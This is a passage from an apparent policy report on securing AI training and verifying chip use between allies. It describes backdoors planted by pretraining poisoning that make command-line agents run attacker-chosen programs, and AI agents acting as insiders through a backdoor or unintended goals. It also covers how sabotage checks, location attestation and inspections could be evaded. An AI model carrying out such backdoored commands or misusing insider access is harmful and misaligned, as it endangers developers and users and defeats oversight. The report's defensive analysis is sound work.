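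A later experiment addressed some of these doubts. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work in a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

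The backdoor survived. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur on that company's machines without any help from the attacker. The largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle one and 13.1 percent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5 percent. The rates for a single attempt would be lower. For example, an agent with an 8 percent chance of misbehaving each time would do so at least once in 32 independent attempts about 93 percent of the time. But an agent at work may take thousands of actions, and one malicious action may be enough for a saboteur.

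Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after initial training, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. When requests lacked the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 percent of samples.

At 0.1 percent poison, Hu and colleagues' training set contained about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' 2025 study. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 2025 study. But all three models trained on the same quantity of text, so the experiment can't show whether more clean data would have diluted this kind of backdoor.

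*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a case in which clean training did help. The researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training on clean human preferences deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public dataset, but their backdoor was unaffected. One possible explanation is that the preferences concern harmful answers and contain little about which commands to run on a computer. Training on them would then directly correct a model that has learned to give harmful answers, but not one that has learned to run harmful commands. If so, a developer can't count on general safety training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about.

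The alternative is to catch the poison before training. The SL5 draft requires screening all outside data that a model might read, including images, code and configuration files. A random 1 percent sample of the data would include at least one of 250 poisoned documents about 92 percent of the time. For the 13-billion-parameter model, though, that sample would be 2.6 billion tokens, far too much for people to read. Software could read it but might not recognize the poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, poisoned documents written as ordinary technical prose generally worked better than imitation conversations, which are easier to filter out. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

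Developers can make training data harder to poison by using sources that few people can edit. They could also keep older copies of web pages and look closely at sudden changes. This would catch vandalism of an established page better than poisoned text on a new one.

### AI agents as insiders

An agent that manages training jobs or repairs software may have as much access as a senior engineer. It could do harm because of a backdoor, because someone has tricked it, or because it pursues a goal in a way its developers didn't intend. Agents can't be vetted through references as job applicants can, so access limits have to cover software as well as staff. An agent should have its own account, with only the permissions that its current task needs. It shouldn't be able to approve its own code, change its own permissions or delete its own logs.

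A second copy of the same model is a poor choice for the other half of a two-person rule, because both copies would share any backdoor. At least one approval for a dangerous action should come from a person. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission systems for agents third in importance among all the security work they considered. (One of the authors co-founded a start-up that develops tools for monitoring agents.)

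### Checking the training run

To investigate a bad result, an operator must know exactly what produced it. When data or code passes screening, the approver can sign a hash of each file, as is done for programs in the weight enclave, so that later changes can be detected. During training, a protected log records which files the machines used, in what order, and with which settings and random numbers.

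A signature doesn't help if the approved file was already poisoned, but the record makes cleanup easier because the operator can find everything else from the same source and see which models trained on it. Thiergart and colleagues also want a record of which detector version screened each file, so that the operator can scan old data again when a better detector is available.

The operator can check the computation by repeating some of the steps. Methods for catching accidental errors are a starting point. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a method that looks for changes to the weights that are likely to raise the loss suddenly or produce invalid numbers, and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. The paper doesn't test the method on training spread over many machines.

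Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and compare short fingerprints of the results, because the most damaging errors in their experiment hardly affected the loss. For most other errors, they check whether one machine's numbers differ unusually from the other machines' numbers. With some additional protection for the rest of the calculation, these checks kept the training of two models of roughly 1 billion parameters close to normal and added between 1.65 and 6.76 percent to the running time.

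These checks rely on errors being random and brief. If a saboteur has altered the program, every machine running it will produce the same wrong answer each time. To catch tampering, the operator has to repeat the step on different machines, with a copy of the code that another team controls. The operator should also keep the choice of steps secret until the original work is finished, or the saboteur will leave those steps alone.

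If the operator repeats a randomly chosen share s of the steps, and a saboteur alters k of them, the chance of repeating at least one altered step is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose the 100-day run has 100,000 steps, or 1,000 a day, and the saboteur alters 1 percent of them. Repeating 1 percent of all steps would give about a 10 percent chance of catching the sabotage on any one day and about a 95 percent chance within 30 days, with an average wait of about ten days. Over the whole run, the checks would use about one day of computing, which seems worthwhile if the alternative is losing 40 days. The checks are much less likely to catch a saboteur who alters only a few steps.

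The operator can check a training run by repeating the work from one saved checkpoint to the next and comparing the result with the saved one. It also has to confirm that each stretch of training begins with exactly the weights that the last one produced. Otherwise, someone could replace the file between two correctly run stretches, and repeating the calculations would not reveal it.

The comparison is difficult because large training runs are not perfectly repeatable. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. In Xia and colleagues' tests, clean runs of the same 135-million-parameter model differed by up to 0.009 in loss at some point during training. The operator can force a fixed order of calculation, which may slow the run, or accept small differences, in which a careful saboteur could hide some tampering. For an important run, the fixed order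 is probably worth a modest slowdown, at least for the steps that the operator repeats.

### Sabotage or a faulty chip?

Most of the errors these checks find will have innocent causes. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks, according to Xia and colleagues. At that rate, a 100-day run would have between seven and 14 such events without any sabotage. The estimate covers only Google's hardware, and rates elsewhere could be quite different. It also excludes the visible hardware failures that happen every day in large clusters.

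An unusual number of errors is therefore only weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose a run averages ten silent errors, which occur independently. About one run in five would have 13 or more by chance, so three deliberate errors would not stand out. Twenty or more would occur by chance in only about one run in 300 and would justify an investigation.

The pattern of errors is more informative, and engineers can test it by moving the same job to another machine. If the error stays with the old chip, the cause is probably a hardware fault. If it appears on any machine running a particular software version, they should compare that software with the signed original. Errors that occur only when one account is active, or only in the most valuable run, would be even more suspicious. None of these signs is conclusive, since a bug can also follow a software version, and a saboteur could tamper with just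 one chip to make the error look like a defect.

The operator should take the suspect machine out of the run and repeat the affected work without waiting to learn whether the cause was a fault or sabotage. But it should keep the machine and its logs for examination, because wiping and reinstalling everything, the normal response to a fault, would destroy the evidence.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

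Suppose the operator in the earlier example saves a checkpoint at the end of every day. Corruption begins at noon on day 30, and engineers discover it at the end of day 70. If they have a test for the defect, and the defect persists once it appears, they can test the checkpoint from day 35, then the middle one of whichever half remains, and so on. They will need at most seven tests to identify day 29 as the last clean checkpoint. If each test takes a few hours and the machines are idle for two days in total, the loss is as follows.

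| Part of the loss | Days | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training from day 30 to day 70, now useless | 41 | 98.4 million |
| Waiting while engineers find the clean checkpoint | 2 | 4.8 million |
| Total | 43 | 103.2 million |

The 100-day run now takes 143 days. The earlier estimate for a one-gigawatt site with half a million accelerators was $27 million a day, so a fifth of the site costs about $5.4 million a day and the 43 extra days waste around $230 million. If random checks had caught the sabotage after ten days, the loss would have been about 12 days, or $65 million.

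An operator who had kept only the last week's checkpoints would have had to restart from the beginning and lose 72 days, so old checkpoints are worth keeping. Encrypting them limits the added risk of theft, and storing their hashes elsewhere means a saboteur can't quietly replace a clean checkpoint with a damaged one.

Rolling back works much less well against poisoned data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a 100-day run, the model will see the first one after about ten hours on average, so practically every checkpoint will come after it has seen some poison. The operator could remove the remaining documents and restart from around day 20, when the model had seen only 50. This might work, because Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few to create their gibberish backdoor, but nobody seems to have tested it for a more complicated one. A cautious developer that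 had found all 250 documents would restart the run from the beginning.

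## What would an allied government need to know, and what must stay secret?

An ally could also find answers to most of its questions in the protected log that helps an operator trace sabotage. But anyone who read the log would learn how the developer builds its models, so the operator can't simply hand it over. The two sides first have to agree on which facts the ally needs. They can then look for a way to confirm those facts without revealing the rest.

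### Eight claims that an ally could check

A checkable claim about chip usage includes a quantity, a place, a period and a margin of error, as in "this site held 100,000 accelerators on June 1, give or take 500." Promises of "transparency on chip usage" or responsible use are too vague to check. Eight kinds of claim, running roughly from least to most revealing, would cover most of what an ally might want to know.

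| Claim | What an ally could decide from it | What a full answer could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The site has a certain number of accelerators | Whether to approve the next shipment | The developer's capacity and how fast it is growing |
| The chips are where the host says | Whether someone has smuggled or resold them | Which halls an attacker should aim at |
| The declared company controls them | Whether a barred company or an army is behind the project | Customers, and administrators whom a spy could bribe |
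| They were busy for a certain share of the time | Whether the host has capacity to spare | Finances, and the times when an outage would do most harm |
| They were serving users, not training | Whether the host is developing a new model | Research schedule and release dates |
| No training run exceeded an agreed size | Whether to ask for talks or safety tests | Model size, amount of data and training methods |
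| The ally received its agreed share of capacity | Whether to pay, seek compensation or build its own site | Total capacity and how much other customers use |
| No barred use took place | Whether to suspend the agreement | Almost everything, including customers' data and military work |

The order is only approximate, since a military may care more about hiding its chips than about hiding how busy they are. How sensitive an answer is also depends on how precise it is. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a chip that reports its location could reveal only the general area. That would be enough for an export rule that bars certain countries, but of little use to someone planning an attack.

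The size of a training run is a good example of how an exact answer can reveal more than the ally needs. The number of operations in a run is roughly

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens it trains on. If the host reported 10^26 operations and 20 trillion tokens, the ally could work out that P is about 830 billion. A simple "yes, the run was below the limit" would give away neither number.

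What an ally needs to know also depends on how the agreement defines its share. If the host promises 10 percent of the site's capacity, the ally has to know the total to check that it got its share. If the host promises 50 million accelerator-hours a year, the ally can count what it received and doesn't need to know anything about other customers. However, a fixed amount doesn't grow when the site does.

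An ally might also want a promise about the models themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible rules, including one that a developer must share access to its best model. The ally can test the model it receives, but it can't confirm that this is the best one without knowing about all the others. The last claim in the table, that no barred use took place, is even harder to confirm because the ally would have to know about every use. The paper covers only work that takes thousands of chips several months, and notes that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes.

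### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security. A verifier needs information to judge whether the host is complying, but the same information may help someone harm the host.

The risk to a host of letting an ally verify a claim depends first on how sensitive the information is. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his security forces worked and that foreign powers would use this to attack his regime. The risk also depends on how much the method reveals beyond the claim itself. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal system of verification, partly because inspectors of civilian biotechnology companies might have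 learned their trade secrets. Finally, the risk depends on how much the verifier could find out anyway. If a satellite already shows the size of a data center, the host loses almost nothing by confirming it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, notes that intelligence agencies want to know everything about an adversary's weapons, while a verifier needs to know only about what a treaty limits. An ally should therefore be able to say which decision each piece of data will support. If it can't, the host has a good reason to withhold that data.

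Harack and colleagues think that inspectors walking through a data center would see the layout, hardware and connections they came to see, but would be very unlikely to learn highly sensitive secrets. This is convincing for theft, since inspectors can't read model weights by looking at a rack, but less so for sabotage, because a saboteur would want to know where the pumps and guard posts are. The host could show inspectors only the server halls. Harack and colleagues also advise against putting AI hardware next to military equipment.

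A second difficulty is that proving something exists is much easier than proving it doesn't. A host can show an inspector 100,000 chips but can't show that there isn't another building full of them. Harack and colleagues describe three partial remedies. The host makes specific declarations that the verifier can check. The verifier also looks for omissions, for instance with its own intelligence services. Because a given set of chips can do only so much work, every hour the host accounts for also leaves less time for hidden work.

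### How checking an ally differs from checking a rival

Much of the research on verification assumes that the two sides are rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Because neither trusts the other, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of sensitive information leaking during verification because they think the alternative might be human extinction. An ally checking whether it got its computing time would struggle to justify such intrusive measures.

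Allies have several advantages. They may already exchange secrets and have officials cleared to handle them. They can write penalties into a contract and take disputes to court or arbitration. A country that supplies the chips can also stop supplying them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on certified regulation of the most capable AI, and sketches a joint AI project between the United States and its allies.

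An ally can also often accept a less certain answer. The Congressional Research Service explains that the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if the country could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. A breach by a friendly host is usually less dangerous, so the verifier has more time. This may not hold for superintelligence, because even a friendly country's secret lead could be alarming.

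But some risks are greater between allies. Their companies often compete in the same markets, so a figure for how busy the chips are could be valuable to an ally's cloud provider, even if an enemy general might ignore it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that nuclear negotiators also faced pressure to protect commercial secrets and their countries' industries. An ally may also pass the host's information to a third country or lose it to hackers.

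Allied governments change, and a host can't take back what it told a previous one. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2011 that the United States and Russia might have more confidence in each other since the end of the Cold War, but would still want to monitor each other. Relations have worsened since then, so it would be sensible for a host to prefer disclosures that quickly lose their value to an adversary. For example, last year's average workload is much safer to share than the location of the backup generators.

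An ally receiving help may distrust the government offering it. Harack and colleagues recount that when the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal, Pakistan's government worried that the Americans could use it to stop the weapons from working. No method available at the time could settle the doubt. A data center operator might have the same fear about a monitoring device supplied by an ally. An ally that rents computing power abroad also can't verify that it will still have access next year. Harack and colleagues treat continued access as a matter of political commitment, because the host keeps physical and legal control of the machines.

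Close allies sometimes share extremely sensitive equipment under looser rules than those that apply between rivals. The United States stored and prepared Trident II nuclear missiles for Britain at a base in Georgia. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, US negotiators insisted that Britain could arm these missiles as it liked without changing the number of warheads counted for American missiles under START I, the 1991 arms treaty with the Soviet Union. A rival might well see a pool of chips shared between allies as a similar exception and ask for those chips to be counted.

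### What arms control can teach

START I gave each side a right to data from the other's missile tests. A missile in a test flight broadcasts measurements of its own performance, called telemetry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains what the testing country had to hand over within 50 days:

- tapes of everything the missile had broadcast
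- a description of how the data was encoded
- the names and locations of the measurements needed to work out the missile's acceleration, when its stages separated and when it released its warheads

The testing country also had to provide an acceleration profile within 65 days, according to the protocol text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The profile helped the other side estimate how heavy a load the missile could carry.

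The parties had to label other measurements but not explain what they meant. Data broadcast from the reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead, came with no explanation. The parties also kept a narrow right to encrypt some data from the front of the missile, for example in up to two tests a year of one current type. A data center could likewise disclose when a job started and how many chips it used, but not the details of the model. But under START I, each side gave the other the complete tapes, so analysts could study the unexplained parts for years. A host would be safer handing over a hash commitment and keeping the record itself.

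The treaty also had a procedure for unreadable data. A country that received an unreadable tape had 45 days to complain, and the other had 30 days to explain or send a new copy. If that failed, either could take the matter to a joint commission. AI clusters would need a similar procedure, because hardware fails every day and a gap in a log usually has an innocent cause.

Countries can change their minds about sharing. During negotiations for the successor treaty, New START, Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reported that the dispute was delaying the agreement. The treaty, signed in 2010, kept a more limited exchange, and its telemetry annex excludes any data that originates in reentry vehicles.

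The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is a model for continuous monitoring. Countries declare how much material they have and where it is. Inspectors measure the material, compare the building with its declared layout and install surveillance equipment. Cameras and seals keep working between visits, so the agency doesn't need to keep an inspector in every room.

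Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of this nuclear inspection system, although it has faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Under an earlier version, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. An ally that checks only the data center it is invited to visit could make the same mistake. Baker also notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, which is a reason to start with simple claims, such as the number of chips, before negotiating over workloads.

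Baker thinks the nuclear record is encouraging about sharing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But missile bases are guarded by soldiers and designed with an attack in mind, while most data centers have chillers standing in the open. The address of a large AI site is usually public anyway, so the host has more reason to protect details of what is inside the fence than to hide the location.

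Information barriers, which physicists developed for inspecting nuclear warheads, come closest to revealing only what the verifier needs. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a computer compares the reading with an agreed value, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that the device doesn't always show green, and the host has to trust that it isn't secretly recording. Both therefore need to examine it before use, and neither should be left alone with it afterward. For AI, a sealed verification facility would play the same role, and Harack and colleagues propose that both sides build and guard it.

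Yes-or-no answers can reveal the approximate size of a training run if the verifier can ask enough questions. If an ally could ask whether the run exceeded any size it chose, it could halve the range of possible sizes with each question, and ten questions would narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range. The agreement should therefore fix the thresholds in advance and limit the number of questions.

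### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But it is much harder to tell what a chip is doing. Harack and colleagues describe computation as "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do a given calculation and an outsider can't tell which one did. A rack used to answer customers' questions could be training a military model a few minutes later without a visitor noticing any change.

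Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around "breakout time", roughly how long a country would need to build a weapon. For chips, the equivalent depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators that can each do 10^15 operations per second, and a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate.

| Size of training run | Time on the whole site | Time on 5 percent of the site |
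|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 4 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 10^26 operations | 29 days | 19 months |

The first two rows are the limits in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 operations and ban training above 10^24. The third row is a threshold that Belfield described in 2024 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. If an ally cares only about runs of that size, a check every week or two could catch one before it finished, and the host could leave 5 percent of its work unexplained without much risk. To enforce the lower limits, the ally would need almost continuous monitoring and a nearly complete account of the work, which would expose far more of the host's work. Using a finished model for a forbidden purpose might take only seconds.

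## How can allies confirm how many chips there are and where?

An ally can estimate the number of chips from paperwork, satellite images and electricity figures without entering the building. A more precise count requires inspectors or signed reports from the chips. Both are also more demanding for the host, so it makes sense to start with the other methods and use these only if the claim being checked requires more precision.

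### Counting from outside

The least intrusive method is a declaration. The host lists the serial number and location of every accelerator, and the ally compares the list with the manufacturers' sales records. The host may already have such a list, since NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* calls for a live record of every GPU's region, rack and node. That record also includes each chip's current workload, which the host would have to remove before sharing the record.

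A host that wants to keep the serial numbers private could hash each line of the list with a random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the contents. The ally would see how many lines there were, and the host would reveal only the lines an inspector asked for.

Sales records would expose a host that bought 80,000 chips and declared 60,000, but they would miss any chips it bought from smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

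Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on the chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the chips, a hidden site may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several smaller sites.

Satellite images show the buildings, substations and chillers. Counting the chillers gives a rough upper limit on the heat the site can release, and therefore on the power its computers can use. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But a scientific supercomputer gives off the same heat as an AI cluster, and a half-empty hall may already have all its chillers.

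Power figures allow a better estimate. If P is the power that the site draws and p the power per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, the number of running chips is

N = P / p

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, a site that draws 100 megawatts has about 71,000 chips. An error of 10 percent could leave about 7,000 chips uncounted. That may be acceptable to an ally that worries only about the largest training runs, but not to one enforcing a low limit.

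The estimate is less accurate when a data center mixes generations of chips. 1.4 kilowatts per chip roughly fits Nvidia's H100, from 2022. The newer 72-GPU racks need about 1.7 to 2.1 kilowatts per chip including cooling, so 100 megawatts would run only 48,000 to 60,000 of these chips. An ally that doesn't know the mix can't choose the right value for p.

The meter also doesn't measure the site's computing power. Suppose the host declares 100,000 old chips that draw 1 kilowatt each, then replaces 40,000 of them with 20,000 new chips that draw 2 kilowatts each and work four times as fast. The meter still reads 100 megawatts, even though the site now has 20,000 fewer chips and 40 percent more computing power.

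Power figures don't include chips that are switched off, and a utility bill leaves out any electricity the site generates itself. To count chips from their power use, the ally needs only long-term averages from meters on every power source. These averages reveal much less about what the chips are computing than second-by-second readings would.

### Counting inside

Inspectors can check a random sample of the serial numbers instead of all 71,000. If 1 percent of the declared chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to come from all over the site, though. The 71,000 chips would fill about 990 racks of 72 GPUs each. If the missing 1 percent were ten whole racks, an inspector who checked four complete racks to save time would look at almost as many chips but have only a 4 percent chance of finding any missing.

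Sampling from the host's list can reveal only missing chips. To find undeclared ones, the inspector has to pick places in the building at random, including storerooms, and check that the chips there are on the list. Labels are weak evidence because anyone can copy one, so the inspector should also verify the chip's identity electronically.

Visits should be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the US bill requires only "periodic" audits, which could give a company time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The point is sound, and nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. A highly secure site would still need perhaps a few hours to find cleared escorts.

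A video tour directed by the auditor is cheaper than a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the host could stage the tour or use AI to generate a false video feed.

An inspector's count can go out of date as soon as the inspector leaves, but cameras can help confirm that the counted chips stay in the building. Whole racks can leave only through a few doors, so cameras outside the loading docks may be enough to detect their removal. Placing cameras there also complies with the draft SL5 standard, which bans them in secure rooms. However, a single chip fits in a bag, so cameras are better at catching large removals than small ones.

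Seals show whether someone has opened a door or cabinet. They work well on exits that nobody uses, but are less practical on the racks. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of the 71,000 chips failed each year, technicians would replace about ten a day and break a seal nearly every time. The host would have to log each replacement, and the ally would have to account for the broken chips as well as the new ones.

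A verifier can count chips without visiting the site by asking each one for an attestation report, which the chip signs with its own key. Valid replies from 71,000 different keys are good evidence that the host has at least 71,000 chips, as long as nobody has extracted the keys. The host could still have more, because it can hide chips by leaving them disconnected. This method therefore works well for detecting when someone has smuggled chips out of a site, but an ally that fears a secret stockpile still needs inspections.

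### Working out where a chip is

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often can't get through a data center's walls and that an attacker can fake them. The main alternative measures how quickly a chip answers. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If t is the time for the round trip and v the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

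d = v × t / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 in a vacuum. A chip that returns a signed reply within 5 milliseconds is therefore within about 500 kilometers if the signals travel by ordinary fiber, and within 750 kilometers whatever the route. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light through a vacuum.

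| Time until the signed reply arrives | Greatest distance by fiber | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, but it could be in Malaysia. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in either country. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be close enough to each one to reply in the time measured.

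The estimate is less precise because cables take detours, routers hold messages briefly, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. If a chip is 200 kilometers away by fiber, the signal's round trip takes only 2 milliseconds, but 3 milliseconds of other delays would raise the fiber estimate to 500 kilometers. A host can make a chip look farther away by answering late, but not closer, because no signal travels faster than light.

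This reasoning fails if somebody has copied the key from the chip. The timing shows only where the key is, so a machine near the landmark could use the copy to answer promptly while the real chip was on another continent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security problem for location reports. Attackers have already extracted attestation keys from server processors.

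A relay is a computer near the landmark that passes the message to a distant chip and returns the signed reply, so it doesn't need a copy of the key. The detour adds delay, so a strict time limit would expose the relay. But if the verifier allows 20 milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only five, the relay could use the spare 15 milliseconds to cover an extra 1,500 kilometers of fiber. The verifier should allow no more than the fastest possible signing time.

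The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they are still a strong deterrent because anyone smuggling chips for a large data center would have to fake thousands of locations. This argument is persuasive if smugglers have to attack each chip separately, but it would be much less so if one flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips.

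Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites from another outlet. That can't distinguish neighboring data centers, so an ally that cares about one particular building still needs an inspection.

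Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which machines regularly confirm that their neighbors are still there. This shows that the machines are together, but not where they are. If an inspector had already located a few of them, prompt replies from the others could presumably show that the group hadn't split up.

### Where the technology and the law stand

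Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on H100 chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence seems to be the most widely used tool. It was optional for customers when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it. A small program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program is open source and can only read data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

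On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. It gave no start date and didn't explain how audits would verify a chip's location. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing.

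Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. A company spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of GPUs are in service in approved countries. If both figures count the same kind of chip, which is uncertain, the tool covers less than 1 percent of them.

An air-gapped site couldn't use a tool that reports to an outside cloud service, so its host would have to rely on inspections. IAPS points out that network checks also reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

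In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

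The final text was still unpublished, though Eastland's sources said it had changed little. An earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. Companies could comply through on-site audits or delay-based checks. If a reliable company keeps continuous control of the chips, its own confirmation that none are missing would also be enough. The department could require different methods in different regions, and could waive the requirements if they burdened US competitiveness too much.

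The June version does little to help an ally check an American site, because it exempts chips inside the United States and provides for reports to US authorities but not to other governments.

### Back doors, cost and surveillance

Nvidia's objection was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Under the June version of the Chip Security Act, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or to meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. This is reassuring, but it isn't a clear ban, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* slightly overstates the case when it quotes Nvidia's slogan and replies that the Act explicitly forbids such mechanisms.

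The basic method of location verification times a chip's reply, which doesn't give anyone access to the data on the chip. Some critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to put a back door into encrypted devices, but the comparison seems unfair to this basic method.

Buyers who accept location checks now also have reason to worry that a later update might add a way to switch their chips off. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans a stricter bill under which advanced processors would need a license to run and would have to verify it before connecting (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026)). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses deactivating chips that turn up in prohibited countries.

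In July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The agency mentioned American calls for location tracking but published no technical evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. China had a commercial interest in discouraging purchases of American chips, but an ally might reasonably ask Nvidia whether its chips have back doors. Open-source monitoring software only partly answers that question, because buyers can read its code but can't see everything in the firmware underneath.

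The mandate could also weaken security. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that it would build an "attack surface", meaning more places where an intruder could try to get in. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* offers some support for this, reporting that a security firm found 32 banned chips through another Nvidia monitoring tool, which outsiders can often reach, sometimes without a password. That access helped uncover likely smuggling, but a spy could use the same kind of access to learn about a legitimate site.

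In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has decided to make its own tool compulsory for some customers, which makes the association's claim harder to defend but doesn't show that the tool would work against a capable smuggler.

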